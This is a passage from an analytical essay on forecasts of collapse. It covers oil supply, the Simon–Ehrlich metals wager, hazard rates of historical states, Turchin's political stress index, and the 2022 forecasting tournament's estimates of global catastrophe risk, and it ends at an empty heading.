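The disruption was also a partial test of what a shortage would do. It removed 8 million barrels a day, more than 7 percent of supply, almost at once. Under the average forecast in Duncan's article, a loss that large would have taken three years. Prices rose and diesel ran short, but no economy collapsed. The comparison is limited because countries could draw on stored oil and expected the supply to return.

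Some forecasters did predict collapse. L. F. Ivanhoe wrote of an "inevitable doomsday" and an "economic implosion". Duncan's "Olduvai theory" predicted that industrial civilization would last about a century and end around 2030. The theory depends on a steep fall in energy use per person. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* shows that world energy supply grew by 15 percent between 2015 and 2025. Population grew by about 11 percent, so energy per person rose slightly.

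### Conventional oil and energy return

People who still expect a peak in oil supply reply that these totals combine conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells, with other kinds. Campbell and Laherrère were writing about conventional oil, and its production has been roughly flat since about 2005, so by that measure their date was quite good. In 2004, John Hallock and colleagues made a range of forecasts for conventional oil, and when they checked them ten years later, production was closest to the lowest ones. Those forecasts also show a steep decline over the next few decades, which can't be checked yet.

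Counting only conventional oil can defend the predicted date of the peak, but not the predicted consequences. Cars and tractors run equally well on fuel from shale, so a collapse would require the total oil supply to fall. The original forecasts also predicted that conventional output would fall soon after the peak, but it mostly stayed level.

Growth in oil production since 2018 has depended heavily on the United States. *May World and Non-OPEC Oil Production* (Ovi, 2025) uses US government data on crude oil and condensate, a light oil from gas wells. The rest of the world produced 69.9 million barrels a day in May 2025, down from 72.7 million in November 2018. That is a good reason to worry about what might happen when American shale production declines. But OPEC and its allies held back production for much of that time, so the fall does not show that other countries had run short of oil.

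The reply also concerns the energy return on investment, which Turner used to check World3. Shale wells take a lot of drilling and decline quickly, so a barrel from shale may leave less energy for other uses. The share left over is 1 − 1/R, where R is the return. If R averaged 20 in 2000, 95 percent of the energy was available for other uses. Production has risen by 35 percent since then, so the world would have less net energy from oil than in 2000 only if the average return had dropped below about 3.4. (The threshold is somewhat higher after adjusting for liquids from natural gas, which contain less energy per barrel.) Turner cites estimates between 10 and 20, far above that threshold.

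Duncan also pointed out that oil production per person peaked in 1979, at 5.5 barrels a year, and had fallen to 4.3 by 1999. It has not returned to that peak, and was about 4.5 in 2025. Average incomes have risen greatly since 1979, as people used oil more efficiently and replaced it with gas and coal in power stations and boilers. Oil production per person can therefore decline without a collapse, at least when the decline is slow.

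The eventual peak in total oil production may come from falling demand. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* found that oil demand grew by only 0.65 million barrels a day in 2025, less than half the average increase of the 2010s. If electric cars bring production down, the production curve could look just like Hubbert's, as the curve for Pennsylvania's coal did.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Another test of scarcity is price. If a metal is becoming harder to supply and buyers cannot easily do without it, its price should rise faster than other prices. The economist Julian Simon expected metal prices to fall relative to other prices in the long run, because he thought high prices lead people to use less, recycle more, look for new deposits and invent substitutes. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it.

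Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose the period and the metals, $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose between September 1980 and September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price fell. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

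Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, give the real fall in the basket's price as 36 percent, which seems to imply a payment of about $360. Ehrlich's cheque was larger, probably because it was in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58 percent over the decade, so $365 in 1980 dollars is about $576 in 1990 dollars. By the same arithmetic, the basket still cost about $1,000 in 1990, almost exactly its 1980 price, and Ehrlich lost because nearly everything else had become more expensive.

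Copper's real price fell by about 24 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). With 58 percent inflation, its nominal price rose by about 20 percent. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) therefore can't be right when they write in *Luck or skill?* that the nominal prices of all five metals fell as well as their real prices.

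Simon took a large risk. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which an investor profits if a price falls. Simon could never win more than the value of the basket, but his possible losses had no limit, and he let Ehrlich choose the metals. A larger basket would have made luck less important. According to Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Simon would still have won with a set of 42 commodities compiled by the economic historian David Jacks.

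### Why reruns of the wager disagree

Several researchers have asked who would have won if the two men had bet in other years. The table compares their answers.

| Rerun | Periods | Prices relative to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year periods, 1900–2008 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
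| Our World in Data | Separate decades since 1900, each metal on its own | Consumer prices | About even |
| Pooley and Tupy | All ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | Hourly pay | Simon wins 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy | The same, without war years | Hourly pay | Simon wins 69.9% |

The result depends heavily on the years chosen. The original decade was one of the 15 worst for the metals in Kiel and colleagues' data, so Simon was lucky. The best was 1998 to 2008, when China was industrializing rapidly. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2009), an earlier draft with data only to 2007, put Ehrlich's average gain at 10.5 percent. With one more year of data, the average was 12.8 percent. If nothing else changed between the versions, this increase implies that the metals gained roughly 240 percent over the one added decade.

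Kiel and colleagues' 99 periods are also much weaker evidence than 99 independent periods would be, because they overlap. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the one from 1951 to 1961. The data cover only about eleven separate decades, and Ehrlich's 61 percent win rate would amount to about seven of them. A fair coin tossed eleven times has a better than one-in-four chance of landing heads at least seven times. The result is still good evidence that Simon's win did not settle the argument, but it does little to show that Ehrlich was right.

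Pooley and Tupy instead divided each metal's price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the time someone must work to buy it. The dollar price of the five metals rose about 30-fold between 1900 and 2019. Consumer prices also rose about 30-fold, so the metals cost about the same relative to other goods in 2019 as in 1900. Hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so the working time needed to buy the metals fell by 87 percent.

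Measuring prices in working time favors Simon in every bet. Pay rose faster than consumer prices by an average of about 19 percent a decade, so Ehrlich wins only if metal prices outpace inflation by more than that. The two men bet on inflation-adjusted prices, which show whether metals have become scarcer compared with other goods. Prices in working time matter more for collapse because they show whether people can afford the metals. If workers can buy nearly eight times as much metal for an hour's work, their society is moving away from the kind of collapse in World3's standard run, even if the metal is no easier to mine.

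Excluding war years is harder to defend. The original contract had a clause cancelling the bet if the United States was at war when the bet ended, and Pooley and Tupy use it to exclude 37 years. These include the world wars and, because they count the War on Terror, much of the period after 2001. That removes many of the years in which Chinese demand made metals expensive, though the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did not cause that demand. Simon would have won only about a quarter of the excluded periods. The 54 percent figure, which includes every year, is the fairer result for their measure.

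### Prices since 1900

Both men's claims were about the long run, so a century of prices is a better test than any single decade. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data found that, after inflation, the five metals cost roughly as much in recent years as in 1900, though prices swung widely in between. Chromium may be an exception, since its average price was higher in recent decades than in the early twentieth century. Meanwhile, the world's annual output rose about 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. Better mining and processing must have roughly offset the depletion of the richest ores.

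Jacks's data are a little less favourable to Simon. Kirchner reports that they show a modest upward trend in real commodity prices since 1950. In 2024, copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980, while the index of all 42 commodities was lower. The starting year matters here too, because prices were high in 1980. In a bet made in 1900 on the metals in Jacks's data, Simon's side would have been ahead for the first 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900.

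Assuming that real prices stay constant predicts the prices of these metals about as well as Ehrlich's or Simon's theory does. This counts against Ehrlich's theory, because demand grew enormously and he expected that to drive prices up. It also falls short of Simon's prediction that prices would fall, unless one measures prices by the working time needed to buy the metals.

Prices are a weak guide to the distant future, however. Mining companies and traders gain little by acting today on a shortage they expect in fifty years, for the same reason that companies do not explore that far ahead. Short-term prices can be even less informative. One day in April 2020, an American oil price fell below zero because the pandemic had cut demand so suddenly that traders ran out of places to store oil. Deming treats this as proof of "overwhelming petroleum abundance", but two years later the price was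 above $100 a barrel.

Oil was not part of the wager, and its long-run price has risen much more than that of most metals. After inflation, a barrel cost between four and five times as much in 2025 as in 1970. Depletion probably explains some of this, since companies now drill in deep water and dense rock they would once have ignored. OPEC explains some of it too, because its members can produce oil for far less than they charge and limit output to keep the price up.

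## Breakdown rates and instability forecasts drawn from past states

Forecasts based on food, oil or metals each assume a particular cause of collapse. Hundreds of states have ended, for many reasons, so researchers can estimate, without assuming a cause, how often states end. Other researchers have looked for conditions that preceded past revolutions and civil wars, then measured those conditions in modern countries. Neither method directly measures civilizational collapse, because the first counts the endings of single states and the second predicts unrest inside them.

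### From dates to a hazard rate

Survival analysis, which doctors use to study deaths and engineers use to study machine failures, can also be applied to the lifespans of states. In an invented sample of 20 states, four lasted less than a century, eight lasted one to two centuries, four lasted two to three, two lasted three to four, and two lasted longer. The table shows the yearly hazard rates by century of age, calculated as −ln(S)/100, where S is the share of states that survived the century among those that reached it.

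| Age reached | States reaching it | Ended within the next century | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 0.22% |
| 100 | 16 | 8 | 0.69% |
| 200 | 8 | 4 | 0.69% |
| 300 | 4 | 2 | 0.69% |

Fewer states ended in their third century than in their second only because fewer were left, and the risk to each survivor was the same. In this set, states were safer in their first century, and age made no difference after that. The last row depends on four states. The rate would be 1.39 percent if three of them had ended instead of two, and 0.29 percent if only one had. Estimates for very old states are always uncertain because so few states last that long.

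An average lifespan can't show whether states age. If states had a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, whatever their age, they would last 200 years on average, but a 300-year-old state would be as likely as a new one to survive another century. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) gives the naked mole rat as a mammal that comes close to this pattern, with a nearly constant risk of dying at every age. In humans, that risk doubles every six or seven years.

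### The lifespans of premodern states

Before 2023, the largest study of this kind covered 42 ancient empires. Its author, Samuel Arbesman, found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Another hypothesis, which *Theories and Models* traces to Benoit Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb, is that the longer a human institution has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The pattern appeared both in 324 states from the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, covering 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and in 291 from Seshat, a large databank of historical societies. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the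 pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. They also used both early and late estimates to allow for disputed dates.

The study found that the risk of failure stops rising when a state is about 200 years old, so a state that reaches that age is not due to fail. Popular accounts misleadingly describe this finding as a "shelf life" of 200 years.

The researchers suggest several reasons why states might become more fragile, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity, but lifespans alone can't be used to determine why states end. Some independent evidence of fragility comes from the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before a collapse. But similar records don't exist for most premodern states, and Resource's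 *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) notes that the few known examples are not conclusive.

The rising curve is not universal either. *Cliophysics* (2010) fitted hazard rates to modern African political systems and found that few showed a steady rise. In some countries the risk of a change of system started high, fell and then rose again, while in others it rose to a maximum and then declined.

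### How the dataset dates a state

The results depend on what counts as a state and what counts as its end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources by coercion from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. A state must have an apparatus formally able to impose rules, authority that does not depend on one ruler's charisma, and continuous control of an area larger than a single city. Kemp also considered how much experts agreed that each candidate was a state.

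He and an assistant compiled the dates from existing lists of empires and states and from other historical sources. They recorded the years in which experts generally think a state's form, function or sovereignty changed significantly, and entered a low and a high estimate where experts disagreed. They used no numerical threshold to decide when a state had ended. A single year can stand for a long process. For example, they dated the end of the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean to 1177 BCE, although their collapse took decades.

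Kemp and his assistant left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), whose supposed collapses are among the most famous.

The rule about charisma could also explain part of the ageing pattern. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died would fail that test, so the dataset would omit a state that ended very young. Historians are also less likely to have records of states that lasted only a few years. Both omissions could make young states look safer than they were. In the invented example, suppose the list had missed twelve states that lasted less than a century. With those included, 16 of 32 states would have ended in their first century, and the hazard rate would be 0.69 percent at every age. But twelve is more than a third of the total, so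 missing states probably can't explain the whole rise.

The levelling after two centuries may also have a statistical explanation. If some states were sturdier from the start, the fragile ones would mostly end early, leaving a larger share of sturdy ones among the survivors. The average risk could then stay level even while every state was becoming more fragile.

### Applying the rates to the modern world

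Past states lasted about 200 years on average, so they ended at an average rate of about 0.5 percent a year. There are several reasons not to use that rate for civilization today, where it would imply a 39 percent chance of collapse within a century.

Many of the endings in Kemp's dataset were not collapses. It counts the change from the Roman Republic to the Roman Empire as an ending, although Rome's territory and trade kept growing. It also counts changes of dynasty in China that resulted from coups. The dataset marks those cases, but Kemp says that separating true collapses from changes of rulers still has to be done. If one ending in ten was a collapse, the rate falls to 0.05 percent a year, or about 5 percent a century.

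The cases are also regional, and the risk of a global collapse depends on how closely the failures of different states are linked. Suppose ten states each have a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, or about a 5 percent chance of ending in any given decade. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten end in the same decade is less than one in ten trillion. If one failure always brings down the rest, the chance is about 5 percent. Individual lifespans would follow the same pattern in both cases, so even perfect data on them would not be enough to estimate the risk of a global collapse.

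Connections between countries could raise or lower that risk. Resource reports Scheffer's view that modern technology and international economic cooperation may be stabilizing. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the opposite worry, that trouble in a superpower could set off a domino effect, and cites the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as shocks that spread through global links. Both spread quickly, but world output recovered from each within a few years, helped by governments and central banks that were still working. The Bronze Age states are a better example of neighbours failing together, though they were a small part of the world.

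A hazard rate that depends on age is hard to apply to the present system, because there is no agreed date when it began. The United States is 250 years old, the People's Republic of China is 77, and a world economy run on fossil fuels is perhaps two centuries old. Scheffer and colleagues left out states after 1800, partly because many still exist and partly because they thought modern states behave differently.

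### Kemp's case that collapse would now be worse

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) builds a broader theory on this research. He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because he thinks they rest on domination by violence. He argues that they arise where rulers can seize resources such as stored grain, control the best weapons, and stop people from leaving. In his account, elites then compete for status and extract more and more wealth, until a rebellion, drought or invasion brings down a society that might once have survived it.

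Kemp also argues that ordinary people often benefited from collapse, and Wismayer reports some of his evidence in *Humanity's Endgame*. By the end of the western Roman Empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier gains had continued, and they grew taller again after the empire fell. In the decade after Somalia's central government fell in 1991, maternal mortality dropped by 30 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent.

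Kemp thinks a collapse today would be much worse than earlier ones, and he compares progress to climbing a ladder whose lower rungs have gone, so that people fall further the higher they climb. He gives three reasons. First, as he points out in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, elites have often fought to keep power as a society broke down, and they now have nuclear weapons. Second, people in earlier societies could go back to farming or foraging, while most people today do specialized work and depend on distant suppliers. Third, the threats are larger. Past collapses often followed regional climate changes of about 1°C, whereas the whole planet could now warm by about 3°C.

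These are reasons to think a collapse would be severe, but they don't show that one is likely. They also don't rule out recovery. West Germany and Japan were highly industrialized when the Second World War destroyed many of their cities, and both were producing more than before the war by the mid-1950s. However, they had help from an undamaged United States, and after a global collapse there might be no undamaged country to help.

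Some of the evidence that collapse helped people is weaker than it looks. The eight-centimetre figure depends on the assumption that heights would have kept rising for centuries without Rome. People may have grown taller afterwards because war and plague had left more land for each survivor, and skeletons from the later period provide little evidence about the welfare of those whom war and plague had killed. Somalia's improvement followed a famine in 1991–92 that killed more than 200,000 people by most estimates. Somalis also received foreign aid and money from relatives abroad, which a global collapse would cut off.

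The evidence on inequality does not show whether it is a useful warning of collapse. Wismayer reports that signs of rising inequality came before decline or collapse in almost every case. At Çatalhöyük, an early town in what is now Turkey, one measure of inequality doubled over three centuries, and people abandoned the town a few centuries later. But inequality also rose in many societies that did not collapse soon afterwards, so a test would have to compare the hazard rates of more and less equal states of the same age.

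Peace Magazine's otherwise favourable review of *Goliath's Curse* suggests that the section on the future is the weakest part of the book because past collapses are no guide to the future. The review also says that Kemp contradicts his own claim that the modern world is only an intensification of the past. Greater differences between the modern world and past societies would strengthen Kemp's case that collapse would be worse now, but would also make the history of those societies less useful for judging how likely it is. Kemp told Wismayer that the most likely outcome is "self-termination", but he gives no date, so the claim can't be scored.

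### Turchin's political stress index

Peter Turchin, who began his career studying animal populations, has used structural-demographic theory to make a forecast with a deadline. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the theory to explain revolutions such as the English Civil War. It distinguishes triggers, such as a particular killing or a failed harvest, from the pressures that make them dangerous. Nobody can predict the triggers, but the pressures build up over decades. These pressures are distress among ordinary people, competition among elites, and weakness of the state.

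Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula for each part:

- popular distress = (1/w) × share of people living in cities × share of people aged 20 to 29
- elite competition = (1/ε) × e/s
- state weakness = (public debt/GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

Here w is the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person, and ε is average elite income on the same scale. e is the number of elites per head of population, and s is the number of government jobs per head. The political stress index is the product of the three parts.

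Wages also affect the elites. When w is below a certain level, more people have the chance to become rich, so e grows. Turchin assumes that elites share whatever income the workers don't receive, which gives ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population that works. Substituting this into the second part gives

elite competition = e² / (s(1 − λw))

so doubling the number of elites quadruples their competition, if nothing else changes. The square reflects two effects: each member gets a smaller share of the income, and more of them compete for each government post.

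Because the index multiplies its parts, moderate changes can produce a large rise. Suppose half the population works, the relative wage falls from 1 to 0.8, and elite numbers, debt and distrust each rise by half. Popular distress then rises by a factor of 1.25, elite competition by a factor of 1.9, and state weakness by a factor of 2.25. Elite competition rises a little less than if wages had held steady, because lower wages leave more income for the elites to share. Together, these changes make the index more than five times as high.

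Adding the three parts instead would give a much smaller rise, and the arithmetic doesn't show which method is right. The index also has no natural scale, so a fivefold increase means more pressure but does not correspond to any particular probability of a riot, a coup or a civil war.

### The 2010 forecast

In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin wrote that western Europe and the United States were "likely" to become less stable over the next decade. Ten years later, he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against an archive that counts riots and anti-government demonstrations of more than about 100 people. The yearly counts rose about tenfold after 2010 in the United States and the United Kingdom, and also rose in France, Italy and Spain. The data end in 2018, so they exclude the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which were among the largest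 in American history.

Turchin deserves credit for this forecast, because unrest in these countries had been falling for 25 to 40 years and a null model that continued the trend would have been wrong. But unrest was unusually low in 2010, so a null model that assumed a return to the post-war average would also have predicted a rise. Western countries had just been through a severe financial crisis too, which was reason enough to expect protests.

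The forecast had less modelling behind it than the retrospective suggests. Turchin published the details of the American model in 2013, and the British one appeared in 2017. In 2020, he and Korotayev still had full models for only those two countries. So although the forecast covered western Europe, its success in France, Italy and Spain doesn't test the index. Korotayev has also documented a worldwide wave of unrest after 2011. If protests spread almost everywhere, the rise in any one country may have had little to do with its own elites or debts.

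The counts are also open to some doubt because the archive draws on news reports, which vary in how thoroughly they cover protests. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a separate database of American political violence and found similar broad trends, but that comparison ends in 2010, just before the rise they wanted to confirm.

### What would have counted as failure

The letter did not specify how to measure instability, how much it had to grow, or what probability "likely" meant. If riots had fallen while peaceful demonstrations increased, the forecast could have been right by one measure and wrong by the other. The choice of measure matters because the theory is mainly about violence. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s.

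A quiet decade would not necessarily have counted against the theory either. Turchin and Korotayev list influences that the index leaves out, including foreign interference, food prices, revolutions elsewhere and a separate 50-year cycle of violence, and any of these could have explained a failed forecast. A forecast such as "the United States will have at least twice as many riots in 2011–2020 as in 2001–2010, with 80 percent probability" would have been much easier to score.

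Even a clear success would be modest evidence, since unrest could only rise or fall. If the theory gave a rise a 90 percent chance and a coin toss gave it 50 percent, a rise should multiply the odds in favour of the theory by only 1.8. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) shows how forecasters can do better. It used survival models to estimate each country's monthly chance of a leader losing power through a coup or other irregular means. It multiplied the monthly hazard rate for countries at risk by the probability that a given country was one of them. If these were 2 percent and 25 percent, the forecast would be 0.5 percent. Forecasters can test the calibration of such estimates over many countries and months.

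Few researchers have tried to find where Turchin's theory fails. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 35 works on it and found that 16 applied it to a case but only two set out to test it, one of which was the retrospective by Turchin and Korotayev. Most of the applications reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a poor one. Some work within the field has been critical, including a study of Poland that questioned the formula for elite competition.

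### From unrest to collapse

None of the five countries in the retrospective came close to collapse. Their governments survived, and American output grew by more than a fifth between 2010 and 2019 even as the number of protests rose sharply. The United States had also come through the riots of the late 1960s without a lasting loss of population or output. A forecast of collapse would have to show that unrest will bring down the state and that the resulting loss will be large and lasting, and Turchin predicted neither in his letter.

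The theory's historical cases include much worse crises, but they varied widely. The English Civil War killed about 4 percent of England's population. The fall of the Ming dynasty in seventeenth-century China may have killed 25 million people, perhaps a sixth of the population. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe a study of 168 past crises that found their consequences were largely uncorrelated. Knowing that a crisis led to civil war, for instance, is little help in predicting whether population also fell sharply. The index measures the pressure towards a crisis but doesn't predict which kind will follow.

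## Probabilities of catastrophe given by forecasters and experts

In forecasting tournaments, participants directly estimate the probability that disaster will strike the whole world this century, which neither the lifespans of old states nor Turchin's index provides. The forecasts in this section are for global catastrophe (more than 10 percent of humanity dead within five years) and human extinction, not for collapse itself.

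### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues published their journal article on it in 2025, but participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers would be known within a year or two. The other 80 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the institute's research director says that about 500 people applied and research assistants judged who counted as an expert.

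Karger calls the participants a convenience sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes existential risk very seriously. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts had little effect on the final figures, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds.

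The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They explained their forecasts, and the organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations, but few participants changed their forecasts much.

The organisers set aside money to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030, but participants could not be expected to wait until 2100 for a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For the distant dates, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters and experts will say. In a separate experiment on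 short-range questions, 500 members of the public who forecast under this rule did about as well as 500 paid for actual accuracy, and better than 500 who had no incentive.

That experiment supports the method over short periods. It provides less support for the figures that follow, because the institute mainly reported participants' own beliefs, and Karger says participants received no reward for those answers.

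### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median probability of each outcome by 2100, in percent. The experts in each row are specialists in that subject, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13 | 12 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.55 |
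| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0018 | 0.01 |
| Any cause | 9.05 | 20 | 1 | 6 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, according to Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute. The two groups agreed on asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks apart from disease, for which there is a long record. Both put the chance of extinction from these causes at about 0.004 percent. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything.

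Some of the expert medians come from very few people. The 8 percent is the median answer of thirteen nuclear specialists. The organisers kept catastrophic pathogens out of the team discussions and asked about them in separate surveys, because they feared participants would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, so each of their medians is one person's answer.

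Participants reached their numbers in different ways. For nuclear weapons, most started from a base rate of zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some then applied the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n years has a yearly probability below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear catastrophe gives an upper limit of 3.9 percent a year. The superforecasters' median works out at about 0.05 percent a year, some 75 times lower, so it depended almost entirely on judgement about near misses, leaders and the size of a possible war. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that changing the base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

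Forecasters had more history to draw on for disease. Most teams estimated that pandemics killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of about 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year, which would imply a 20 to 24 percent chance of one by 2100. The superforecasters gave 3.6 percent for a natural pathogen and the biology experts gave 8.1 percent. Both groups cut the historical rate heavily because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. Some reduction seems reasonable, but its size is hard to judge because Covid-19 is the only large test of modern vaccines against a new pandemic, and it killed a far smaller share of the people it infected than plague once did.

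### Converting the forecasts to a hazard rate

A baseline for the world without advanced AI needs the risk from everything else. About 78 years separated the tournament from the end of 2100, so the superforecasters' 9.05 percent for any catastrophe implies a hazard rate of

h = −ln(1 − 0.0905)/78 = 0.12% a year

The same calculation gives 0.03 percent a year for AI. If the causes act independently, their hazard rates add, so subtracting AI's rate from the total leaves about 0.09 percent a year for all other causes, or a 7 percent chance of a non-AI catastrophe by 2100. Rounded to 0.1 percent, this rate can serve as the background risk in a model of when to build advanced AI.

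Participants also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, so the superforecasters' hazard rates can be split by period.

| Period | Any cause | AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.10% | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.11% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

The last column hardly changes, so a constant rate is a fair summary of what the superforecasters believed.

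The experts gave 20 percent for catastrophe from any cause and 12 percent for catastrophe from AI, which leaves 0.12 percent a year for other causes. This is close to the superforecasters' figure, even though the two groups were far apart on AI. But the subtraction is even less reliable here, because the 12 percent comes only from the AI specialists. Adding the experts' medians for nuclear and pathogen risks gives about 0.16 percent a year. The same sum for the superforecasters, which also includes asteroids and similar risks, gives 0.08 percent.

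These methods disagree because medians of separate questions don't add or subtract like one person's answers. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 0, 2 and 10 percent, and the risk from all other causes at 4, 10 and 1 percent. Ignoring overlaps, their totals are 4, 12 and 11 percent. Subtracting the median for AI, 2, from the median total, 11, gives 9 percent for the other causes, but the actual median for those causes is 4. The error in the tournament is probably smaller, since people who gave a high figure for one risk tended to give high figures for the others. If the forecasters had ranked in the same order on every question, subtracting the medians would have been exactly right, apart from overlaps.

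A harder problem is that nobody in the tournament forecast a world without advanced AI. Williams notes that participants gave all-things-considered estimates, so their figures for nuclear war and pandemics already include any effect AI might have on those risks. Karger gives the example of AI making biological weapons easier to build. If AI accounted for a quarter of the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the rate without AI would drop from 0.09 to about 0.08 percent a year. AI could also lower risks, for example by speeding up vaccine design. If participants expected it to halve the danger from natural pathogens, the rate without AI would be closer to 0.11 percent. Corrections of this size matter less than the disagreement between forecasters, but the tournament doesn't show how large the corrections should be.

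History provides a very rough check on the superforecasters' figure. The Black Death of the fourteenth century may have killed more than a tenth of humanity within about five years, and few if any other events in the past two thousand years did the same. One such event in two thousand years is a rate of 0.05 percent a year, and three would be 0.15 percent. The superforecasters' figure falls between these rates, but partly by coincidence, because they thought disease much less dangerous than it used to be and attributed more than half of the remaining risk to nuclear weapons, which did not exist before 1945.

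### Ord's estimates and a later attempt to settle the disagreement

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, and from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30. He warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

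Removing AI from Ord's total by the same method leaves a hazard rate of about 0.08 percent a year. This is close to the superforecasters' rate for the death of a tenth of humanity, but Ord was estimating something much worse. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent tyranny. His rate is ten times the nearest figure from the superforecasters, their non-AI extinction risk of about 0.008 percent a year. His broader definition probably explains only part of the gap. The two nearly agree on nuclear war, which Ord puts at 0.1 percent over the whole period and the superforecasters at 0.074 percent, but his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs.

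The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people to find out why thoughtful people differ so much about AI risk. According to its summary, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

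The two groups' views were closer than their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance across nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. Karger suspects that general views about how fragile the world is also play a part, which would help explain why people who give higher risks for AI also tend to give higher risks for nuclear war and disease. If that is right, the background rate partly measures temperament, and asking more people of the same kind won't make it more reliable.

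### How the short-range questions turned out

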